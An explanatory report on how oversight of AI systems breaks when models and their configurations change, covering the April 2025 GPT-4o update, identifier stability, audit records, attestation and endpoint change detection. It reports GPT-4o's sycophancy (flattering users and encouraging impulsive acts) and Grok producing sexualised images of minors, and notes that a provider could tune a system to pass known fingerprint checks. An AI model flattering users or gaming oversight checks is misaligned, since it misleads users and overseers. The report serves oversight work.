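# Keeping accounts of AI system behaviour consistent across versions and deployments for oversight

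## What oversight loses when an AI system changes

People who oversee an AI system approve it for use, monitor it, investigate it when something goes wrong, or decide how far to rely on its answers. Few of them can inspect its inner workings, so they depend on an account of what the system tends to do with which inputs, assembled from documents, test results and experience. But developers replace whole models within months and change the instructions, filters and software around them even more often. An account that was accurate when written can therefore become false without any visible sign. Keeping these accounts accurate is a task for developers, for the organisations that build on their models, and for auditors and regulators.

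### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-documented case, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the release, gives ChatGPT's users at the time as about 500 million a week. The new version flattered users. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer review OpenAI published on 2 May. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

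The cause lay in training. A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it answers an input. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a huge body of text, then adjust them in narrower rounds of training called fine-tuning. GPT-4o's fine-tuning had two steps. The model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers, several reward signals scored them, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

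OpenAI's April update combined several candidate changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

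The candidate then went through the usual review. An evaluation is a set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, and when no simple rule works, developers often have another AI model, called a judge, assign the scores. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their response with that of users on the old one. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each candidate at length, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process included no evaluation for it. The company relied on the positive results and launched, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

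The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The same kind of feedback had probably helped to produce the sycophancy, so a version that pleased people more would have scored better.

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation), which mitigated much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April free users already had the old version back while paying users were still waiting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Within six days ChatGPT had run on at least three combinations of weights and system prompt, all under the name GPT-4o.

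The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned memory and problem-solving in technical subjects, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI announced nothing further because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that the notes had contained too little information. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that users could not tell which version they were talking to, because the label had not changed. Researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

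### One name, many configurations

The Sunday-night repair changed ChatGPT's behaviour without changing the weights, which are only one part of what produces an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis list the other parts: system prompts, retrieval components that fetch documents for the model, tools, safety filters, classifiers that detect misuse, settings that control how the model picks its words, serving software, hardware, and the routing of requests between machines. All of this together is the system's configuration. A deployment is a configuration in use by a particular group of users.

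A provider can offer a model as a snapshot, which is a dated version with a fixed name, or through an alias, which is a general name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI changed the model behind its alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A product built on that alias in the spring had therefore changed models four times by December.

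A snapshot is a more reliable basis for describing a system's behaviour, though less reliable than its users may suppose. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that the weights behind a model's identifier stay fixed. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can still change, which occasionally makes a small difference to behaviour.

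Some changes outside the weights last for weeks. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of its model GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and, by mistake, also at the Extended setting, which is meant for questions that need depth. It corrected the error on 4 February. Other changes affect some products but not others. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude to three separate changes in the company's coding tool Claude Code and two related products. The API, through which outside developers reach the models, was unaffected, so an auditor who tested Claude through it could not have found the fault.

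### Documents, evaluations and people

People who approve a system assume that the public will get the same system the testers did. People who monitor it need to know how it normally behaves so they can notice when it deviates. Some automatic monitors also depend on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Investigators have to establish what the system was doing on a given day, which can be impossible. Ristea and Mavroudis cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which was reported in December 2025 to be able to generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. Anyone who acts on an answer also has to judge how much weight to give it.

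The account that all these people use has three carriers: documents, evaluations and people's own experience.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that developers often neglect to revise documentation after an update, and that even revised documents may be too general to help with a particular decision. OpenAI describes its safety testing in public reports called system cards when it launches a major model. But GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, so anyone who relied on its launch document in the spring of 2025 was reading about a model several revisions old.

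Evaluation results apply only to the configuration that was tested. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding images, and it advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. The model names did not change. A chart-reading score from 23 September therefore describes a configuration that customers could no longer use by the end of that week. Up-to-date evaluations can also miss a change completely, as OpenAI's did in April 2025 because they included no test for sycophancy.

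Part of the account of a system's behaviour is unwritten and known only to the people who use it. Through repeated use, they form a mental model of when to trust the system and when to overrule it. Hatherley cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted users' mental models. The joint performance of person and system dropped steeply and recovered only as users relearned the system. In the last days of April 2025, someone who had learned to treat ChatGPT's approval of a plan as mild evidence for it was relying on a habit formed with a different model.

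People sometimes notice a change in a system before anything else detects it, as the testers' unease shows, but their impressions are hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. When infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

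### Update opacity

A user who does notice a different answer will want to know why it changed. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts who inspect the model cannot say why, in general, an input *x* that led to the output *z* in the previous version now leads to *y*.

Update opacity is related to the black-box problem, in which nobody can say why a model produces *y* from *x*, but it concerns the relation between two versions of a model. Common explanation methods, such as maps that highlight the regions of a scan with the most influence on a diagnosis, work only on the current version. They may give a doctor a fair idea of where today's diagnosis comes from but no idea why last month's was different.

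Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who matches the first in every relevant respect. The new diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because an update can raise average accuracy while making some individual answers worse. Hatherley warns that users may defer to it anyway because they are mentally exhausted or assume the latest version must be superior. The doctor also has reason to wonder whether the first patient's diagnosis was right.

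The doctor can face the same puzzle without any time passing, by walking into another hospital whose copy of the system has learned from different patients. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call change over time "diachronic evolution" and difference between copies in use at the same moment "synchronic variation". They were writing about medical systems that go on learning after installation, and they concluded that regulators would have to monitor every copy as well as the product as a whole. Developers can sometimes keep the copies identical by training them on all the sites' data together, but this may mean worse care for patients at a particular hospital.

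Copies of a centrally hosted large language model can differ because of staged releases, A/B tests, versions for particular jurisdictions and other such reasons, though they do not usually learn separately at each site. On 29 April 2025, a free user and a paying user could have asked GPT-4o the same question and received answers from different weights. Anyone comparing last month's test with today's has to make sure that both ran on the same deployment, or they could mistake a difference between copies for a change over time.

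Human experts also revise their opinions, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur, citing doctors' confusion when advice on protective equipment kept shifting early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It is still fair to expect more of software, because a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind and affects far fewer decisions than a model in wide use. Chatbots can also respond when asked why their answers changed, but a chatbot ordinarily has no access to the process by which its predecessor reached an answer, so its explanation of the difference is a guess.

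Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, extend the idea from models to whole systems, because a new threshold or interface can also change how users should interpret an output. They distinguish three causes: the information that would explain a change may not exist, users may be unable to access it, or they may receive it in a form they cannot use.

The information needed for an explanation does not exist if nobody logged, measured or preserved it. OpenAI acknowledged such a gap in August 2024, when it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer. It wrote that it would have liked to say exactly how the responses differed, but that methods for measuring and communicating such differences in detail still needed research.

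In other cases the information is in a technical file or another department, or arrives after the decision it should have informed. People at OpenAI knew about the testers' misgivings about GPT-4o before the launch, but the public could read about them only in the company's review on 2 May, after the episode was over.

Information about a change may not help the people who need it, even when they have access to it. A clinician may be entitled to read an update's documentation but have no time to open it during an emergency. A loan officer learns nothing useful from being told that overnight retraining shifted a neural network's weights.

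These problems need different remedies. Publishing more cannot supply a measurement that nobody made, and adding detail to an unreadable notice makes it worse. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which improves access. That promise would have achieved little on 25 April, because the company did not yet know what it had released. Its decision to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process addresses the cause more directly.

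### A stable account of a changing system

Ferrario and Hatherley reject the simplest response, which is to stop changing systems, because a system's surroundings change as well. Hatherley describes a hospital whose neighbourhood grows richer. The new patients have different illnesses, so a diagnostic system that learned from the old population can become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Its published accuracy figure is then wrong, so freezing a system does not guarantee a true account of it. Freezing would also block the many updates that are repairs, such as the return to the older GPT-4o and the image fix of September 2026.

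Oversight can continue however often an AI system changes, provided that at each change someone either confirms that the existing claims about the system still hold or corrects them. Each claim also needs a record of the configuration it describes, with an identifier that keeps leading to that configuration for as long as people rely on the claim. Ristea and Mavroudis call this property referential stability. These requirements don't include notifying everyone of every change, which would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only changes above a threshold of relevance to the user.

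Overseers have to record which configuration a finding describes before they can detect that the configuration has changed. They can then measure how far behaviour has shifted, provided that the graders and benchmarks have stayed comparable, and look for differences that no existing test covers. They can use the results to repair the monitors that read the model's activations, revise documents and approvals, and inform the people who operate and review the system.

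## Recording which system a finding describes

Suppose a test report states that a chatbot refuses 98% of requests for help with fraud. This statement claims both that somebody tested a system and got this result, and that a person who opens the chatbot today is using the same system. Even a flawless test supports only the first claim. The second needs separate evidence, and Ristea and Mavroudis set out what that evidence would have to show.

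### Identifiers and configurations

Ordinary software security has mostly solved this problem. The public record of a security flaw lists the affected versions of a program, so anyone can check whether their copy is one of them. Released versions do not change, and users can confirm that a copy is genuine by checking its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character of the file is altered.

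Users of a hosted AI model have a name and no file to check. Ristea and Mavroudis use the word "resolution", written *r*, for whatever leads from a name to a configuration. When someone uses an identifier *i* in circumstances *c* (a time, a region, a type of account), *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that answers, or ⊥ if nothing does. Let *C* be all the circumstances in which people want to rely on a claim, such as every European user over the next year. The identifier is referentially stable over *C* if there is a single configuration *s* such that

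*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

A claim is "bound" if its identifier is stable across the circumstances in which people intend to use the claim and resolves to a configuration rather than to ⊥. An "unbound" claim may still be true of the tested system, but later readers cannot use the identifier to find out which system that was.

The stability of a model name therefore depends on how widely people want to use a claim about it. The name may refer to one configuration for one customer during one afternoon and to several across a year. A finding recorded under that name then identifies a single configuration in the customer's notes for the day, but not in an annual report. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, has three kinds of identifier that differ in stability. Git computes a commit hash from the content, so the hash cannot come to refer to anything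 else. Programmers attach a tag to a release and by convention leave it there, though they can move it. A branch name follows the newest work by design. A model alias such as chat-latest behaves like a branch, while a dated snapshot is closer to a tag, because it stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it.

The definition requires the same configuration throughout, but Ristea and Mavroudis count a failure only when an identifier leads to "materially different" configurations. Whether a difference is material depends on the claim. Switching to new hardware could invalidate a claim that the model gives word-for-word identical answers without affecting a claim about its refusal rate. Someone has to make that judgement for each finding, and it becomes important when the only evidence of change is a string of characters.

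### Repeating a test, keeping an audit valid, comparing hosts

Researchers repeat each other's evaluations to check them. If the identifier is stable and a second team fails to get the published result, either the result was wrong or the two teams used different methods. If the identifier is unstable, the model may also have changed, and the second team cannot rule that out. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this problem most serious in research on misuse and on mental health, where independent replication is a central safeguard.

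An auditor faces this problem over a longer period. The auditor may certify a model before its release and later need to know whether the public is using the same system. If the model's name can't settle that, the remaining options both take a lot of work. The auditor can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

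Ristea and Mavroudis use the Grok case as their example because outsiders still cannot identify the faulty version or the repaired one. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of Grok-generated child sexual abuse images that spread on the social network X at 23,000 or more. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the company properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying "Grok's functionalities" into X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

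Investigators can judge a company's risk assessment, which is what the Commission asked about, from its internal documents without knowing a version number. Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that the audit trail was "effectively broken" is therefore too strong for that question, but it is right about the remedy. An investigator who sends Grok the same prompts today and gets refusals cannot tell whether xAI retrained the model, put a filter in front of it or restricted the feature for certain accounts. These repairs would fail in different ways, and a later release under the same name could undo any of them.

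The same difficulty arises between two hosts at the same time. Microsoft's cloud service Azure offers OpenAI's models, and many companies host models whose weights are public. A host may compress the weights to save money, or substitute a smaller model, and keep the name. A customer of Vercel, a company that resells access to models, raised a similar suspicion in the forum thread *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*. The customer was paying for "gemini-3-pro", but benchmark results looked like those of its successor. The suspicion was reasonable because, according to Google's release notes, the company shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If the suspicion was correct, an evaluation of the original model would not have described what this customer was buying, and the customer could not have told from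 the name which model it was.

### The system_fingerprint study

Responses from OpenAI's older programming interface can include a field called system_fingerprint, a short string that is more precise than a model name. OpenAI says it represents the backend configuration behind the response. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether an evaluator could use it as a stable identifier.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Two of the names were aliases, gpt-4o and gpt-4.1, and four were dated snapshots. Each measurement was a set of 100 identical requests from one account in the United States. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero. They also fixed the seed, the number that determines the remaining random choices. Because they kept everything on their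 side constant, any variation in the fingerprints had to come from OpenAI's side.

The number of distinct values ranged from 37 for the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for the alias gpt-4.1. The most common value accounted for between 7.2% and 18.8% of responses, depending on the model. Snapshots varied somewhat less than aliases, but gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a supposedly fixed version, returned 163 distinct values in two months.

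This rules the field out as an identifier. If an evaluator recorded the fingerprint of one response, fewer than one in five later responses would match it, even if nothing important had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis also argue that the figures undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent serving configuration. The evidence for this is weaker, because OpenAI has not published exactly what a fingerprint value stands for. It might identify a group of machines or a build of the serving software, and dozens of these could run the same weights side by side. An early user's log in the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique* fits this reading, since four trials of gpt-3.5-turbo returned one value three times and another once. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide states only that users "may" see different outputs when the value differs. Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints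 but did not compare the answers that came with them, so their study cannot show that behaviour changed 223 times, or at all. OpenAI also warns of a small chance that responses differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint are all the same.

The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprint values with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which agrees with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version. A large collection of fingerprints could therefore help identify the snapshot behind an alias. To learn whether fingerprint variation within one snapshot matters, somebody would have to group the answers by fingerprint and check whether they differ more between groups than within them.

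This is becoming harder to do because OpenAI has deprecated the field, meaning that it advises against further use, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

### A test record that a later reviewer can use

Since no single identifier is adequate, an evaluator has to write down the parts of the configuration one by one. Take an invented case. An auditor tests a housing-advice chatbot that a city runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, and finds that it withholds other tenants' personal details in 294 of 300 attempts to extract them. A usable record might look like this:

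| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding and intended use | Withheld details in 294 of 300 attempts; supports the city's approval of its public website, for all users, until the next change to any part below |
| Date and time | 2 December 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC |
| Model weights | claude-opus-5-5, both as requested and as named in the responses |
| Access route | Claude API, version 2026-10-21; the city's live account; requests sent from Dublin |
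| System prompt | Full text, with its hash |
| Tools | Definitions and code of the tenancy lookup and the appointment booker, with the Git commit hash |
| Retrieval | Copy of the 1,240 advice documents as of 1 December, with a hash; the search returns the five best passages |
| Filters | City's personal-data filter, version 3.2, threshold 0.8; Anthropic's own classifiers: unknown |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature: this API version does not accept it; reasoning effort: high; maximum answer length: 2,000 tokens |
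| Serving software, hardware and routing | Unknown |
| Test and scoring | All 300 prompts; the scoring rule; the judge model with its version and instructions |
| Raw outputs | Every conversation in full, with tool calls, retrieved passages, timestamps and all metadata |
| Reference prompts | 12 short prompts, 25 answers to each, collected on 2 December and again on 5 December |

The record should include the intended use because stability depends on it. For example, a test through the city's live account supports a claim about the website, but not necessarily one about a staff version with different tools.

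Entries marked "unknown" are as useful as the others because they show a reviewer which changes could have occurred without being recorded. If the auditor leaves an entry blank, the reviewer can't tell whether the auditor couldn't find the answer or forgot to look.

Raw outputs let a reviewer apply a new scoring rule to old answers, or discover that the judge misread some of them. The auditor should keep their own copies, because links to the provider's system can stop working. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for customers' stored reusable prompts and for new work in its evaluation dashboard, so a record containing only links to those services would have lost much of its value that day.

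Months later, a reviewer can send the same 12 reference prompts through the same route and compare the answers with the saved ones. Even an unchanged model varies its answers, so the auditor collects two batches a few days apart to get a rough idea of how much. Good reference prompts are cheap to run and tend to get different answers from different models, as a request for a random number between 1 and 100 does. A few should also be close to the finding, such as borderline requests for a tenant's phone number. A clear mismatch means the finding needs a fresh test. A match is weaker evidence, because the system could have changed in ways that 12 prompts do not detect.

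Evaluators used to make tests easier to repeat by setting the temperature to zero, as Ristea and Mavroudis did. That is becoming impossible. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones on 21 July 2026. Anthropic removed the same three in the API version of 21 October, so a request that includes them now returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Evaluators of recent models therefore need many answers per prompt, where one or two might once have been enough.

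A record of the audited configuration helps an investigator only if the city can also show which configuration produced a disputed answer. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends logging the model version that produced each output and regularly checking that live systems use the approved version.

### Four ways to establish identity

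The record relies on several methods of showing that two systems are the same, and they differ in what they can prove. The simplest is to pin a snapshot by requesting a dated version by name instead of an alias. This takes almost no effort, but it covers only the weights, and the reviewer has to trust the provider's claim that they stay fixed.

A reviewer who can obtain a file can check it against a content hash without taking anyone's word. Hashes therefore work well for system prompts, retrieval documents and public weights. They help little with a hosted model, because a customer can hash the weights a developer has published and still not know whether the hosting company loaded that file.

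Hardware attestation closes this gap. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. At start-up, the hardware measures the weights and serving configuration and issues a signed report of the measurements. The report also covers a cryptographic key that exists only inside the sealed area, and the system signs each answer with that key. A reviewer who checks the signature and the report can tell which configuration produced the answer without seeing the weights. Researchers are also developing zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider prove that it used a model with a given hash while keeping the model secret.

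Attestation would reveal even a deliberate, concealed change. But the provider has to take part and set the system up honestly, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation infrastructure could defeat it. Ristea and Mavroudis name cost as the main obstacle, because running large models this way at commercial scale needs special hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that the AI industry does not yet have. Attestation also doesn't show whether a change is trivial or important. A harmless software patch produces a new report just as a new set of weights does, so a regulator that tied approvals to exact reports would constantly have to decide which changes to allow.

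To take a behavioural fingerprint, someone sends the model a fixed set of prompts, stores the pattern of answers, and does the same again later, much as with the reference prompts. The provider does not have to cooperate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes the aim as an audit trail of change events and of the stable periods between them. Deciding when two patterns differ is a statistical problem. A provider that recognised the prompts could also tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and changing those regularly. If the public prompts show no change and the secret ones do, the provider may have adapted to the test.

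| Method | Cost | Whom the reviewer has to trust | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | Very low | The provider, to keep the weights fixed | The provider says the weights are the same |
| Content hash | Very low | Whoever loaded the file, if the reviewer cannot inspect the system | Two files are identical |
| Hardware attestation | High | The hardware maker, and the provider at set-up | The attested configuration produced this answer |
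| Behavioural fingerprint | Moderate and recurring | Nobody, unless the provider can recognise the prompts | The system probably still behaves the same on those prompts |

Ristea and Mavroudis would use attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions and fingerprints for research and continuous monitoring. Until providers offer attestation, an auditor of a hosted commercial model has to combine a pinned snapshot, hashes of everything the customer controls and a set of reference prompts. This combination is good at catching accidental changes but not those a provider wants to hide.

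### Pinning and its costs

Pinning also affects how an organisation runs its system day to day. FINOS recommends pinning to banks because a new version may bring lower performance, new biases or new security holes, and an organisation that follows an alias receives the new version before testing it for these problems. Under the FINOS procedure, an organisation approves one version as its baseline, tests each candidate against it, gradually introduces a candidate that does better, and keeps a rehearsed plan for returning to the earlier version.

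If a provider repairs a fault only in newer versions, customers who have pinned an older one keep the fault until they finish testing a newer one. FINOS therefore asks organisations to watch their pinned models for newly discovered weaknesses. For urgent fixes, a sensible procedure allows the switch after a short set of essential tests and runs the full set afterwards.

A pin is also temporary. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. A bank that takes three months to approve a new model could not have finished in time if it had started at the announcement. Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, so customers who followed the advice skipped Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 and got several releases' changes at once. Pinning gives organisations some control over when their model changes, but it is most useful to those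 that test new versions as they appear instead of waiting for the retirement notice.

FINOS advises customers to get contractual assurance that suppliers will not forcibly update live systems. Google's recent practice shows why. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October, and began automatically routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists two more cases. On 1 December, after giving four weeks' notice, Google began routing requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different product line. From 15 December, after giving two weeks' notice, it will route requests for gemini-4-argon, which it released on 13 October, to Gemini 4 Carbon.

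An earlier version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* page instead described turning a retired model off completely. Automatic routing keeps customers' products running, which many of them will prefer to an outage, but it is worse for anyone relying on an old finding. When a retired name returns an error, *r*(*i*) becomes ⊥ and everybody notices. If the name returns answers from another model instead, the test record still seems to match the live system, and only someone who reads the release notes will know it doesn't.

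### Keeping old versions runnable

Saved outputs cover only the questions that testers thought to ask at the time. To find out whether GPT-4o flattered users before OpenAI began testing for sycophancy, a researcher has to run the new tests on an older version, which is possible only if that version still runs. An investigator who wants to reproduce an incident also needs a working older version, as does an auditor who suspects that a score improved because the test changed rather than the model.

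Providers retire models because serving them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models on offer. The company acknowledges that retirement restricts research on past models. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went further than any other AI lab had. The promise guards against permanent loss of the weights but does not keep the models running. Reproducing an old finding also requires the serving software, prompts and filters used at the time, which the promise does not mention.

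Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. After retirement, requests to a model fail with an error. Claude Opus 3 is a notable exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* promises to grant these access requests liberally, but makes no similar commitment for other models.

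OpenAI's minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI may shut models down sooner if safety or compliance requires it. In some cases customers can buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but the policy includes no promise to preserve weights or give researchers access. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is half the minimum notice for generally available models, though OpenAI may regard these as specialised variants or be using its exception. All three models were in the system_fingerprint study, so that part of it cannot be repeated through the standard API after the shutdown.

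Google's retirement rules depend on where a customer gets the model. Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, published a lifecycle policy in the first half of 2026 that describes retired models as permanently deactivated. A request for one typically returns an error there, but on the Gemini API for developers it may now reach a different model. A user pointed out in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that Google listed 20 October 2026 for that model on one platform and no date on the other. Google Cloud also postponed the retirement of an image model from October 2026 to March 2027 in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Anthropic's retirement dates likewise do not apply to Amazon's Bedrock service or to the Claude models that Google manages, which is one more reason for a test record to name the access route.

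Independent reviewers can lose access to a model before existing customers do. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, while stating that the models were not deprecated. It deprecated two of them six weeks later. An auditor who opened a new account in October to check a finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have used the model, although earlier users still could. Google Cloud's policy similarly blocks new users one month before a model's retirement date. Organisations that expect an outside audit should therefore arrange the auditor's access while the model is still open to new users.

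Models with public weights avoid most of these difficulties, because an auditor can store the weights, their hash and the serving software and run the old version at any time. Auditors can compare a hosted model directly with its replacement only until the provider retires it. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, have until 22 January 2027 to put the same questions to it and to Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's API.

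## Detecting unannounced changes over time and between deployments

A customer can check a hosted model for unannounced changes without the provider's help by comparing its answers from two dates or two hosts. Real changes are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in an unchanged system's answers.

### Testing an endpoint from outside

An endpoint is an address at which a host serves a particular model. Its answers vary partly by design, because the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities that the model computes. The probabilities also fluctuate, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the result, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Successive requests may also run on different hardware.

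Behavioural fingerprinting therefore has to compare whole distributions of answers. The tester keeps the prompts, settings and access route fixed, samples each prompt many times on two occasions, and raises an alarm if the distance between the two sets of answers is much larger than the endpoint's usual variation.

How testers access a model matters because some software adds text to the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted the requests that several command-line clients sent. By default, the Claude client added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. If an update to the client changes that text, testers may mistake the effect for a change in the model. They can avoid this problem by calling the API directly.

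The alarm threshold must be based on the endpoint's own history because some models are more consistent than others. Huang asked three models the same questions again days or weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. A change in 10% of answers would therefore be alarming for Sonnet 4.5 but normal for Luna.

Cost has limited this kind of monitoring. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day. Newer methods are designed to get more information from each request.

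### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, along with the chosen token. These log probabilities contain much more information than the token alone. If an update lowers the top token's probability from 90% to 80%, most answers stay the same, but the log probability changes visibly.

Chauvin and colleagues test for changes by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and recording the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They repeat this *N* times for each of the two dates or endpoints they want to compare. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they assign it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

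They then average each token's log probability within each batch. If *n* different tokens appear in total, and token *i* has the average *a*ᵢ in the first batch and *b*ᵢ in the second, the test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) · Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

To test whether a given *S* could be due to chance, they pool all 2*N* replies, divide them at random into two groups of *N*, and recalculate *S*. They repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random divisions with an *S* at least as large as the original. If it is very small, the two batches probably came from different distributions.

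The team tested log-probability tracking and other methods on 290 altered versions of five small public models, made by fine-tuning, deleting a share of the weights, or adding random noise. Each method's score was the probability that it would rate an altered model as more different from the original than a second sample of the original, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and a test that compared accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. Changes made by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights, were hard for every method to detect.

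The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and raised an alarm only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The live alarm was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory test, which could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

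Even so, the team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at 7 of the 10 providers. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The rate was about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year at the seven companies that host such models, and 0.3 at OpenAI, Azure and xAI together. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

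None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered an alarm. Yet system_fingerprint varied constantly in Ristea and Mavroudis's later study, even for dated snapshots. The two studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that most fingerprint changes do not come with large changes in the model's probabilities.

The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

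### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

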